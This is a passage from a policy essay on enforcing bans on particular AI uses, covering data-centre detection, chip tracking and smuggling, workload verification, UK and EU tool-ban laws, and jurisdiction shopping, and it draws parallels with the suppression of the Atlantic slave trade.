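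The best evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts is a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The result also does not show how many ordinary buildings such a program would mistake for data centres in a search of a whole country.

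Sales records and company documents cover more chips than satellite images do, but they usually identify the owner rather than the building. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them and placed only 15% in a specific facility. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. These totals go out of date quickly because new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026.

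The authors acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If an owner is trying to hide, the authors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They considered only what is technically possible, and warn that legal and commercial obstacles might stop an investigator sooner.

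Some proposed treaties would control sites far smaller than anyone can find from outside. The smallest site that satellites can reliably pick out has 10,000 H100s, about 600 times Scher and colleagues' threshold of sixteen. Near that threshold, a treaty would depend on honest declarations, informants and records of where chips went.

### Data centres on the seabed

Companies have already put small data centres under water, where cooling is cheap, and some researchers have worried that a government could hide a large one there. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied a hypothetical site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be hard to detect once running. Satellites could not photograph it, and in most coastal waters its heat would disperse before it noticeably warmed the surface. A listening device would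 probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick it up, and the hum of the site's transformers would resemble that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

Building the site would be much more visible. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the power cables that such a site would need. The steel capsules would come from the kind of shipyard that builds submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries have. Analysts can track the ships and watch the shipyards by satellite.

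Repairs would also bring ships back. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government with something to hide would more likely choose a site on land. Their findings also suggest that investigators are more likely to notice a site while someone is building or supplying it than after it is finished, which is a good reason to track the chips themselves.

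### How many chips a banned use needs

If each of the telemarketing company's two hundred agents spends six hours a day on the phone, the company has 1,200 hours of speech to score every evening. A banned service that makes intimate images of real people without their consent might produce 100,000 images a day. The estimates below use assumed speeds, not measured ones. The assumptions are meant to be cautious, so the estimates probably overstate the number of chips needed.

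| | Emotion scoring | Image service |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed speed of one H100 | 100 hours of speech per hour | One image every 10 seconds |
| Chip-hours needed per day | 12 | 278 |
| Chips needed | 1 | 12 on average, 35 at busy times |
| Power | About 1 kW | About 35 kW |
| Daily work that would occupy 10,000 chips | The calls of 4 million agents | 86 million images |

The figure of 35 chips for the image service assumes that demand at busy times is three times the average. The telemarketing company could finish its scoring overnight on one chip that uses about as much power as a small electric heater. The image service would use more power, but the 10-megawatt limit is still nearly 300 times higher. Even if the chips were ten times slower than assumed, both would stay below the limit, with the company needing five chips running day and night and the image service 350.

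The gap is so large because someone who misuses an open-weight model only has to run it. The developer has already trained it, probably in a large, well-known data centre. Satellite searches and electricity records can help enforce a limit on training, but they will miss most banned uses. The exceptions would be services on the scale of a major online platform, which a regulator could find without satellites.

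A small service can also run inside a very large site. If the image service rents its 35 chips in a data centre that holds 100,000, Epoch AI may have mapped the building without knowing about that customer. In either setting, a report from an employee is more likely to reveal the service than a photograph of the roof.

### Following chips from the factory

Regulators could avoid much of this searching if they knew where every chip went after it was made. Advanced chips are unusually well suited to tracking because so few companies can produce them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging process that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow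 each new AI chip from the factory to the building where its owner installs it, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for them.

The simplest tool would be a registry, a central list of who owns each chip and where it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining a registry with a way to check its entries.

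That check works by timing a message, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A late reply doesn't prove that the chip has left the area, because a busy network also causes delays.

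The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, compared timed messages with the alternatives. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only timed messages and physical inspections met all four of the group's requirements, which were to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Satellite navigation, video inspections and companies' own inventory software all failed on security. The researchers also simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. They would still send inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

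The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expected a software version of location checks to cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years, while CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The report also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that their supporters have largely overlooked. It recommends that one organisation keep track of where each chip should be, even when it changes hands several times.

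These checks would do little to enforce a ban on a particular use of AI. A chip's location can show an export-control officer that it was smuggled, but the telemarketing company's chip is in Denmark, where it is supposed to be, and would pass every check while it scored the agents' voices. A registry might help a little more, because if the Danish agency could see that a telemarketer owned a data-centre chip, it could reasonably ask what the chip was for. But many businesses have lawful reasons to own one, and a company that rents its computing would not appear in the registry.

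### The American chip-tracking bill

The United States is close to requiring some form of tracking to keep advanced chips out of China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a timed location check or periodic visits by auditors.

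Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, makes two good criticisms of the bill. Periodic visits are weaker than random or short-notice visits, which nuclear inspectors use. The bill also allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, and such records could later help verify a treaty.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 its American trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but its representatives seem to have been more positive in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill's co-sponsor Bill Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond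 to requests for comment. Nvidia already sells a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to it have a good chance of becoming law. The text was released on 8 December and is more than 4,000 pages long. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and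 Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House had not yet voted.

Even if the bill passes, it may not help European regulators. Under the March version, companies would report problems to the US Commerce Department, which has no duty to enforce EU law. A Danish agency that wanted the data would have to ask for it.

### How many chips go missing

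Smuggling gives some idea of how well governments can track chips today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled there through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this number by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The first started from indictments and news investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left lawful supply chains. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of these. Epoch AI reduced the figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it for undetected smuggling, and arrived at about 530,000. For the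 second estimate, it multiplied the number of illegal-chip dealers in China by their likely sales and got about 700,000.

The share of smuggling that is detected is the least certain part of the calculation. The researchers used a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That median is a little higher than the share of slaving voyages that came before the mixed commissions in the commissions' busiest years.

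Other estimates are broadly consistent. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

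Governments and researchers are getting better at tracing smuggling routes. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, mapped several that were still active in September, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. These methods are suited to catching smugglers who move thousands of chips. The 660,000 missing chips would be enough for almost 19,000 image services like the one above, at 35 chips each. Most operators of such a service would not need a smuggler, because they could buy or rent their chips legally.

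### Older and consumer chips

Tracking at the factory covers only the chips that someone decides to track. The March version of the Chip Security Act would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip that has stayed in the same rack since 2023 could escape the requirement. Software updates might add location checks to some existing models, but owners would have to install the updates. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security features, and they exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis.

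A treaty on the most powerful models can reasonably leave out consumer graphics cards for now, because training such a model on gaming computers would be extremely awkward. Leaving them out is harder to justify for a ban on uses, because these cards can run many open-weight models and shops sell them to millions of people who play video games. If a gaming card worked at a fifth of the speed assumed above for an H100, three of them could handle all the telemarketing company's calls.

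If a government extended the registry to these cards, it would have a list of millions of home computers, nearly all owned by people who have done nothing wrong. The list would not show what the computers were running.

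## Proving a banned use

Suppose the Danish agency has found the telemarketing company's server and has the right to examine it. The agency still has to prove that the company used the server to score emotions. A naval officer who boarded a suspected slaver also had to prove how the ship was being used, and for nearly twenty years most of what he could see on board did not count as proof under the treaties.

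### Ships with captives on board

Under the first treaties, a mixed commission could condemn a ship only if the navy had found captives on it. Those cases were usually easy, and Martinez notes that British and Brazilian judges had little difficulty agreeing about a Brazilian ship caught on the high seas with slaves aboard. But a ship that had not yet loaded any captives could not be condemned, even if it lay off a slaving port with hundreds of shackles in its hold.

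A patrol could lawfully capture a slave ship only after captives were aboard, so captains had reason to load late and fast. A captain could leave the captives with traders on shore until the nearest warship had moved off, then take them aboard quickly and run for the open sea. The navy could do nothing for the captives until they were in the hold, and by then the ship was already trying to escape. Commodore Bullen faced this problem at Whydah.

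Britain first got Spain, in December 1822, and Portugal, in March 1823, to agree that the courts could also condemn an empty ship if it had carried captives earlier in the voyage. A captain could no longer save his ship by landing his captives before the navy caught him. The judges considered the ship's papers, the witnesses' answers, the circumstances of the capture and anything left on board. They could even consider the smell, because a ship that had recently carried hundreds of captives had a well-known stench. The change didn't help against ships on their way to Africa, which had not yet carried any captives.

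### The equipment clause

The more important change was the equipment clause, which let the courts condemn a ship fitted out for slaving even if no captive had ever been aboard. The British judges at Sierra Leone repeatedly asked their government for it. The Netherlands agreed readily, but few slavers used the Dutch flag after 1817. Spain refused in 1830, accepted the principle in 1834 and signed a new treaty in June 1835. Six months later, Spanish officials in Havana had still not received the news. Portugal did not accept the clause until 1842.

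Brazil's legislature never ratified the clause. In 1839 the British judges at Rio and Sierra Leone reinterpreted the existing treaty and began condemning equipped Brazilian ships anyway. The Brazilian judges objected, although one occasionally voted with his British colleague, and the practice soon became routine.

The courts accepted ordinary objects as evidence. Martinez mentions manacles and chains, planks for building a slave deck, and much more food and water than the crew needed. Britain's 1841 treaty with Ecuador listed such items, and finding any one of them was enough to condemn the ship unless the owner proved the voyage was lawful. An owner whose ship carried a listed item also lost his claim to compensation, even if the court released the ship. That removed most of the personal risk that had worried Bullen.

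Slavers carried extra casks for drinking water, but traders who bought palm oil in Africa needed extra casks too. The treaty therefore let a ship's master carry them if he had a customs certificate showing that the owners had given security to use them only for palm oil or other lawful goods.

In all, the courts condemned at least 225 ships with no captives aboard, about two-fifths of all they condemned. Slavers carried about 400 people on average between 1830 and 1850, so these ships might have carried 90,000, more than the courts freed from loaded ships. Martinez warns that the real benefit is unknown, because traders may have sent many of the same people on other vessels.

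Illegal equipment was not always enough to condemn a ship. The judges who tried the *Sirse* at Sierra Leone in 1838 wrote that "of illegal equipment for the Slave Trade there could be no doubt". But the ship had a Portuguese flag and papers, and Portugal had not yet accepted the equipment clause. The court could condemn the ship only after deciding, from the pattern of its trade, that it was really Spanish. Proof also became harder as slave traders learned to leave less obvious evidence on board.

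### Equipped ships under American law

Martinez writes that for many years American law did not cover ships that were equipped for the slave trade but had no slaves on board. This seems odd, because in 1794 Congress had forbidden fitting out slave ships in American ports. W. E. B. Du Bois, in *The Suppression of the African Slave-Trade to the United States of America* (1896), also lists an 1818 act's penalties for equipping a slave ship.

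The two accounts probably describe different things. The American statutes punished people for preparing a ship in an American port, and a prosecutor had to prove that they meant it for the slave trade. The equipment clause applied to the ship, wherever a warship stopped it, and the court could infer its purpose from what was on board. A trader could leave New York with an innocent-looking cargo and pick up shackles in Havana. An American officer who met him off Africa would have had little evidence that anyone had broken the law in New York.

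A law against building an AI tool for a banned purpose is hard to apply if the prosecutor must work out what the builder was thinking, and easier if the tool itself is good evidence of that purpose.

### What counts as equipment for AI

At the telemarketing company, the nearest things to shackles are the parts somebody added for the banned purpose. These might include a program that labels each call "irritated" or "bored", practice recordings on which staff had marked the emotions, or a screen that shows supervisors the scores beside the shift roster. The chip and the speech model in the company's server are not equipment in this sense, because both have many lawful uses.

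A slave ship had to carry water for several hundred people to cross the Atlantic, but a banned use of AI sometimes requires adding almost nothing to a general-purpose model. If the model accepts audio, it may need only a one-sentence instruction to rate how irritated a speaker sounds. A manager could type that sentence every evening and never save it.

The rule about excess food and water also has a rough equivalent. If the company claims that it only checks its agents for fatigue, but keeps a year of recordings sorted by name, an inspector could reasonably ask why. This evidence is weaker than excess water was on a ship, because water took up space that a merchant could have filled with goods, so nobody carried too much by accident. Companies often keep old recordings because storage is cheap.

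### Checking what a chip has computed

Researchers have also looked for proof in the hardware through workload verification, which means checking what computation a chip performed, not only that the chip exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for it. An inspector would need to confirm that the owner has described the declared work accurately and that nobody is doing undeclared work.

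One proposal has six largely independent layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

The layers that depend on people could start soonest because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Offenders could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Eight months earlier, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had similarly judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most methods needed years of further research.

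Both studies focused mainly on very large systems. Baker and colleagues considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. The table applies the technical methods, and the checks a cloud provider could make, to the question of why somebody ran a finished model, which they were not designed to answer.

| Method | What it can show about the purpose | What it exposes |
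|---|---|---|
| Logs of inputs and results | The purpose itself, if the logs are complete and genuine | Recordings, instructions and scores |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether the declared program produced the declared results | The model, the program and a sample of the data, unless special hardware hides them |
| Tapping the network between chips | What kind of job a group of chips is sharing | Potentially everything the chips exchange |
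| Measuring power | How busy the chips are | Very little |
| A cloud provider's customer checks | Who rented the chips and what they said they were for | Identity and billing details, and more if the provider runs the model |

Logs are the most useful evidence of a banned use, but the company controls them and can delete them or never keep any. Baker and colleagues hope that chips could eventually keep their own trustworthy record of what they ran. Even then, a record that a speech model ran for twelve hours would not show whether it measured irritation or fatigue. The inspector would also need to see the program that turned the model's output into a score.

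To have the work rerun, the company would hand over its model, its program, Tuesday's recordings and the fatigue scores it says it produced. The inspector would pick fifty calls at random, run them through the same program on a trusted computer and compare the scores. If the scores match, the fatigue program is real. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips may add up the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

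The inspector then has to check that the chip did nothing else. Even if power readings show that it was busy for twelve hours and the declared work accounts for all twelve, the company could still have scored irritation without declaring it. Most of the computing goes into processing the speech, and once the model has done that, a second score takes almost no extra time.

Accounting for chip time is also too coarse to find a small user inside a large site. An inspector would have to account for more than 99.96% of the chip time in a data centre with 100,000 chips to notice the 35 used by the image service. An inspector enforcing a limit on large training runs could ignore a gap of that size.

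Network and power measurements distinguish training from inference better than they distinguish one kind of inference from another. Scher and Thiergart's most promising suggestion is to limit how fast data can move in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a big training run elsewhere. The limit would not affect emotion scoring or image generation. The telemarketing company's single chip exchanges no data with other chips, so a tap between chips would record nothing.

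Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed device that could reveal more, a secure processor fitted beside an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the chip's owner had declared. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. If it worked, it might detect the undeclared irritation score. But a regulator would have to install one in every office computer that might be used to break the law.

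Stronger proof usually requires an inspector to see more of people's private data. To confirm that the company scored its agents' emotions, someone may have to listen to the agents and read the scores, which is the information the ban is meant to stop employers from collecting. Sampling only a few calls would reduce the intrusion, as would strict limits on how officials use them. The European Parliament and Council already allow the AI Office to use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, and one of their main safeguards is to leave small users out. A regulator that extended these methods to small servers would lose that safeguard.

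In a case like this, ordinary office evidence would probably be more useful than measurements of the chip. A spreadsheet with a column headed "irritation" would be enough, or an email telling supervisors how to use it. The hard part is getting these records before somebody deletes them. The AI Office can order a company to preserve data and documents and to explain how its system works, but only in the cases it supervises. The Danish agency supervises the telemarketer, and it would have to rely on its own powers.

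### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

If the company rents its chip, the cloud provider may be able to help. Banks have to check who their customers are, and policymakers have suggested similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Such a check could identify the telemarketing company, but it would not reveal that it was scoring emotions.

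How much the provider knows depends on what it sells. If it runs the speech model itself, it receives every recording and instruction, so its logs could prove the offence. If it only rents out the chip, it knows who pays, how many hours they use and roughly how much data goes in and out. The telemarketer would then look the same as a business that transcribes interviews, because both would upload a lot of speech every evening.

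Customers can also keep the provider from reading their data by using confidential computing, a feature of some recent Nvidia chips that protects data even while the chip is working on it. Baker and colleagues want to use the same feature for verification, because it could let a chip prove which program it ran without revealing the data. This could help an inspector if the law required customers to produce that proof, but otherwise the feature mostly helps customers keep secrets.

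One easy improvement would be to make customers state what they are renting the chips for. Offenders would lie, but a false statement could later help show that they knew the use was illegal. Requiring providers to read their customers' data would produce much better evidence, but it would do far more harm by exposing the confidential records of hospitals and law firms, which rent computers from the same companies. It would also give offenders another reason to buy their own chips.

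### Bans on tools made for abuse

Lawmakers have recently come closer to an equipment clause for AI by banning certain tools. The EU has banned tools for making non-consensual intimate images and tools for making child sexual abuse material. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence for each kind of tool. The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

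| Rule | Forbidden acts | Test for the tool | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on both kinds of system | Selling or otherwise supplying it, putting it into service, using it | Intended for the banned material, or likely to produce it and lacking adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
| UK offence, child abuse image-generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying it | Made or adapted for creating such images | Not yet in force in late August 2026 |
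| UK offence, intimate image generators | Making, adapting or supplying it | A reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for that use | 29 June 2026 |

The offence covering child abuse image-generators in Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still had no starting date in late August. Section 255 generally leaves the date to ministers, and Kingsley Napley is wrong to give 29 June as the starting date for the whole Act. The offence covering intimate images did begin in June, and police received guidance on it in October, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

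The British offence on child abuse image-generators is the closest match to the equipment clause. Until it was created, Britain banned the images but not the models used to make them. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of one child, and sell the result to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found a web page with links to models for generating images of 128 named victims.

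Once the offence is in force, possessing such a model will be enough for a conviction, even if the prosecutor cannot show that the owner ever made a picture with it. The maximum sentence will be five years. As under the treaty with Ecuador, the accused can offer an innocent explanation but has to prove it. One defence is that they did not know what the file was and had no reason to suspect. Another is that somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

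The offence covering intimate images has a maximum sentence of three years and is narrower in one respect, since it does not punish possession. Police who find such a tool on someone's computer must therefore show that the person made, adapted or supplied it, or offered to.

A company that stores files for other people commits neither offence if it did not know what a customer had uploaded and promptly removes it on finding out. This is fair to honest hosts, but it also gives careless ones a reason not to check what customers upload. The exemption is written for storing and transmitting information, so it is less clear how it would apply to a company that rents out the chip on which the tool runs.

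### Protecting general tools

These laws could also apply to legitimate software. A model that can draw realistic people can probably draw them naked, even if its maker didn't intend it to. Photo editors, medical imaging programs and virtual fitting rooms all alter pictures of bodies. The concern is reasonable because the Commission's guidelines apply the AI Act's bans to general-purpose systems too. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that under those guidelines, providers should not release systems "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way.

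The EU answers the objection partly by looking at intent. A provider breaks the law by offering a website that advertises undressed pictures of the user's classmates, because the site is plainly intended to make them. A user breaks the law only by using a system in order to make banned material. Someone who asks a badly protected image program for a landscape doesn't break the law, nor does someone who gets a banned picture by accident.

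Under the regulation, the provider of a general tool is liable if the system's design makes the banned output foreseeable and repeatable without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate protection against it. Safeguards can include removing harmful pictures from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. They do not have to be perfect, but they should match the best current practice and noticeably reduce the risk. A company that meets this standard can keep selling an image model even if a determined user occasionally gets round the filters.

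In its factsheet on child abuse image-generators, the British government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and says it is aimed at people who optimise models to make such images. The words "made or adapted" support this reading. For intimate images, the test under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is what a reasonable person would think the tool was for. The maker of a tool that fails this test still has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent.

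Both systems also make exceptions for testing. An inspector who checks whether a program can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does produce them. The EU therefore exempts people who have a lawful defence under national law, and its regulation mentions testers who deliberately try to break a system's safeguards. Britain will let ministers authorise organisations to possess the tools for testing.

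The EU's tests are hardest to apply to open-weight models. If a developer releases a model with a good filter, a user may be able to switch it off by deleting a few lines of code. Whether that counts as a "significant technical modification" could decide whether the developer broke the law, but the regulation does not define the phrase. Under the regulation, which corrections are reasonable does depend partly on how the developer released the system, including whether it was released as open source. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained that lawmakers had rushed the new bans through instead of using the AI Act's regular review. A slower process might have produced a clearer definition.

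### Why a tool ban is harder for emotion scoring

A ban on possessing a tool is easiest to justify when hardly anyone has a good reason to own it. That is true of a model trained on child abuse images, but not of emotion-scoring software. The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to track its customers' emotions and forbid it to track its employees'. Since both voices are on the same recording, finding the software on the call centre's server would do little to prove that it was used on employees.

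The palm oil certificate suggests a possible compromise. Lawmakers could let a call centre use emotion software on customers if it kept a tamper-resistant record of whose voices the software had analysed. Many call centres already record the two sides of a conversation separately, so this should be practical. A company that had the software but no record would have to prove that it had not used the software on its employees.

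Honest call centres would have more paperwork, and companies would surely challenge a rule that presumed them guilty and exposed them to the AI Act's heaviest fines. A modest fine for failing to keep the record would be easier to defend. Neither rule would work against a manager who types one sentence into a general-purpose model, because there would be no special software to find. The agency would need a saved copy of the instruction or the scores, or a supervisor willing to describe them.

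## Moving to a jurisdiction that will not act

Good evidence is of little use against someone the law does not cover. A slave trader could often escape a law by buying new papers for his ship. The telemarketing company could similarly try moving its server or its legal home to a country that lets employers score their workers' emotions.

### How slavers changed flags

A merchant ship's nationality determined which laws its crew had to obey and which foreign warships could stop it, so slave traders changed flags as each one became risky.

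American slavers began to sail under the Spanish flag around 1809. In cases like the *Amedie*, British courts were starting to require owners to show that their own country allowed the voyage. American owners could not do this because the American ban had taken effect a year earlier, but Spanish owners could because Spain still permitted the trade.

The French flag lost its appeal to slave traders after 1831, when France agreed to let British warships search French merchant ships. In 1835 Spain accepted the equipment clause, and Martinez finds that voyages under the Spanish flag then fell noticeably while Portuguese ones rose sharply. Portuguese voyages fell after 1839, when Britain began seizing Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent.

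Under this pressure, many traders stopped flying any flag, even though a warship could board a ship without one. Martinez suggests that they wanted to avoid criminal punishment, since a ship with no nationality had no home country whose courts could try its crew. The mixed commissions later gained the power to hold crews until their own governments could prosecute them, which may have made claiming no nationality even more attractive.

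When the slave trade to Cuba revived in the 1850s, most of the ships flew either no flag or an American one. The United States did not let British warships search its merchant ships until 1862, so its flag was the last one under which slave traders were safe from British searches.

Martinez does not claim that the treaties caused all these changes. The slave trade as a whole was growing in the late 1830s, and other things may have drawn traders to the Portuguese flag. The case for a link in 1835 is still fairly good, because overall growth could explain the rise in Portuguese voyages but not the simultaneous fall in Spanish ones.

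She also thinks that people at the time somewhat exaggerated the use of the American flag. In her data, it does not account for most of the traffic between 1830 and 1850. But the data show each ship's place of registration, where known, and some ships carried several flags. Captains reportedly sailed to Africa under the American flag, which kept the British away, and switched flags once the captives were on board. The number of ships that used the American flag for part of a voyage could therefore be much higher than the records suggest.

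### American ships with other countries' papers

pdavis.nl's *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1845* reproduces a letter in which the British judges reviewed that year's captures. The navy had detained or destroyed 75 slavers off West Africa since January. By their colours and papers, 37 were Brazilian and ten were Spanish, while 22 had no colours or papers at all. Only one was American. Yet of the 30 ships that came before the mixed commissions in Sierra Leone that year, 17 were American-built.

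A Brazilian could buy an American ship openly, but the judges described a less innocent sale, in which the American vessel *Atalanta* changed hands in January at Cape Mount, on the African coast. Its American crew left over one side while the captives came up the other. The judges believed Americans had delivered several of the condemned ships in much the same way, and called the practice "notorious".

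They also counted the ships' passports. Of the 21 ships in the British and Brazilian court, 16 had passports from Brazilian ports, nine of them from Bahia, and five had none. Of the nine ships in the British and Spanish court, two had no official papers and two carried old Portuguese passports from Lisbon, which evidently did not stop the navy from treating those ships as Spanish.

Many crews destroyed their papers to avoid the mixed commissions, which questioned witnesses closely and published their testimony, exposing everyone involved in a voyage. A ship with no proof of nationality went instead to a British admiralty court, which questioned nobody unless the owner contested the case. When the judges heard that Spain intended to prosecute the crews of condemned Spanish ships, they predicted that this would mainly lead more crews to destroy their papers.

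Other traders carried papers for more than one nationality. American Heritage's *Patrolling The Middle Passage*, a magazine article written around 1960, describes slave ships that had an American registration and a second, fraudulent set of Spanish or Portuguese documents. If a British warship approached, the captain raised the American flag. If the warship was American, he hid, and a Spanish "passenger" came forward as the captain. Some ships had as many as four captains of different nationalities, each with papers to match.

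The *Rebecca* used this method in 1859. It left New Orleans as an American ship, taking about forty freed people to settle in Liberia. Its real owners, two Spaniards travelling as passengers, had sought the job because it gave them perfect clearance papers. A British warship stopped the *Rebecca* near Liberia and let it go. The Spaniards then took command, loaded almost 1,200 captives near the Congo and landed them in Cuba.

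Warships from two countries could defeat the trick by patrolling together, because no flag would protect the slaver from both. In 1840 the British and American commanders off West Africa agreed to do roughly this, and each would hand over the ships that only the other could seize. The American government disowned the agreement a year later.

### Judging the owner instead of the papers

The British judges at Sierra Leone returned the captives on the *Maria da Gloria* to their captors because the court at Rio had treated the ship as Portuguese and the navy had seized it south of the equator. Portugal had left its seats at Sierra Leone empty, so the British judges were sitting alone, but they thought the treaty gave them no choice. They wrote to London that "as men, our feelings have been greatly distressed".

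Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, thought the decision at Rio was the mistake. In October 1834 he told the judges there that a merchant's nationality depended on where he lived and did business, not where he was born, and that they should follow this rule in future. The ship's owner was a merchant who lived in Rio, so by that test the ship was Brazilian despite its papers. The Rio court could have judged it, and the captives would not have had to sail to Sierra Leone.

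Courts used similar reasoning against ships under other flags, such as the *Sirse*. Around 1840 the British and Spanish court also condemned several ships flying the American flag as Spanish, and Martinez notes that this provoked surprisingly little reaction. The American government had refused to take two of them, the *Eagle* and the *Clara*, after its Attorney General concluded that they were really Spanish.

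A court needed evidence about the owner to apply the test, and slave ships often carried plenty of it. When a British crew searched the *Catherine*, an American-registered slaver that belonged to traders in Havana, they found one log in English and another in Spanish. The American captain was carrying written instructions for persuading naval officers that the Spaniards on board were passengers.

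Palmerston's rule did not help if the owner really lived in a country that had refused to sign a treaty. By the late 1850s New Yorkers were investing growing sums in the slave trade, and checking who really owned a New York ship might only confirm that it was American.

### Four ways to move an AI system

An offender can move an AI system beyond a regulator's reach in several ways, most of which resemble something that slave traders did.

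| Move | Nearest equivalent at sea | What the offender gains | Who may still be within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporating abroad | Registering a ship under another flag | A company that answers to a more permissive government | The people who use the system at home |
| Renting foreign servers | Loading captives where the navy could not search | Evidence in a building that the regulator cannot enter | The company that rents the servers |
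| Serving users from outside | Supplying Cuba without entering a British port | No local office, staff or bank account to seize | The users |
| Running an open-weight model with no responsible provider | Sailing without a flag | No software company to fine | Whoever runs the model |

These moves are much cheaper than they were for slave traders, who had to bribe officials for false papers and pay somebody to pose as the captain. The telemarketing company could rent a foreign server in minutes with a credit card.

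An offender can also split an operation across several jurisdictions. Slavers sometimes divided a voyage between two ships. The *Porpoise*, for example, carried the trade goods and a spare Brazilian crew to Africa, while the *Kentucky* carried the captives away. A search of the *Porpoise* would have found nothing incriminating. The operators of an image service could likewise have one company hold the model, a second rent the chips and a third take the payments, each in a different country and each with fairly innocent records.

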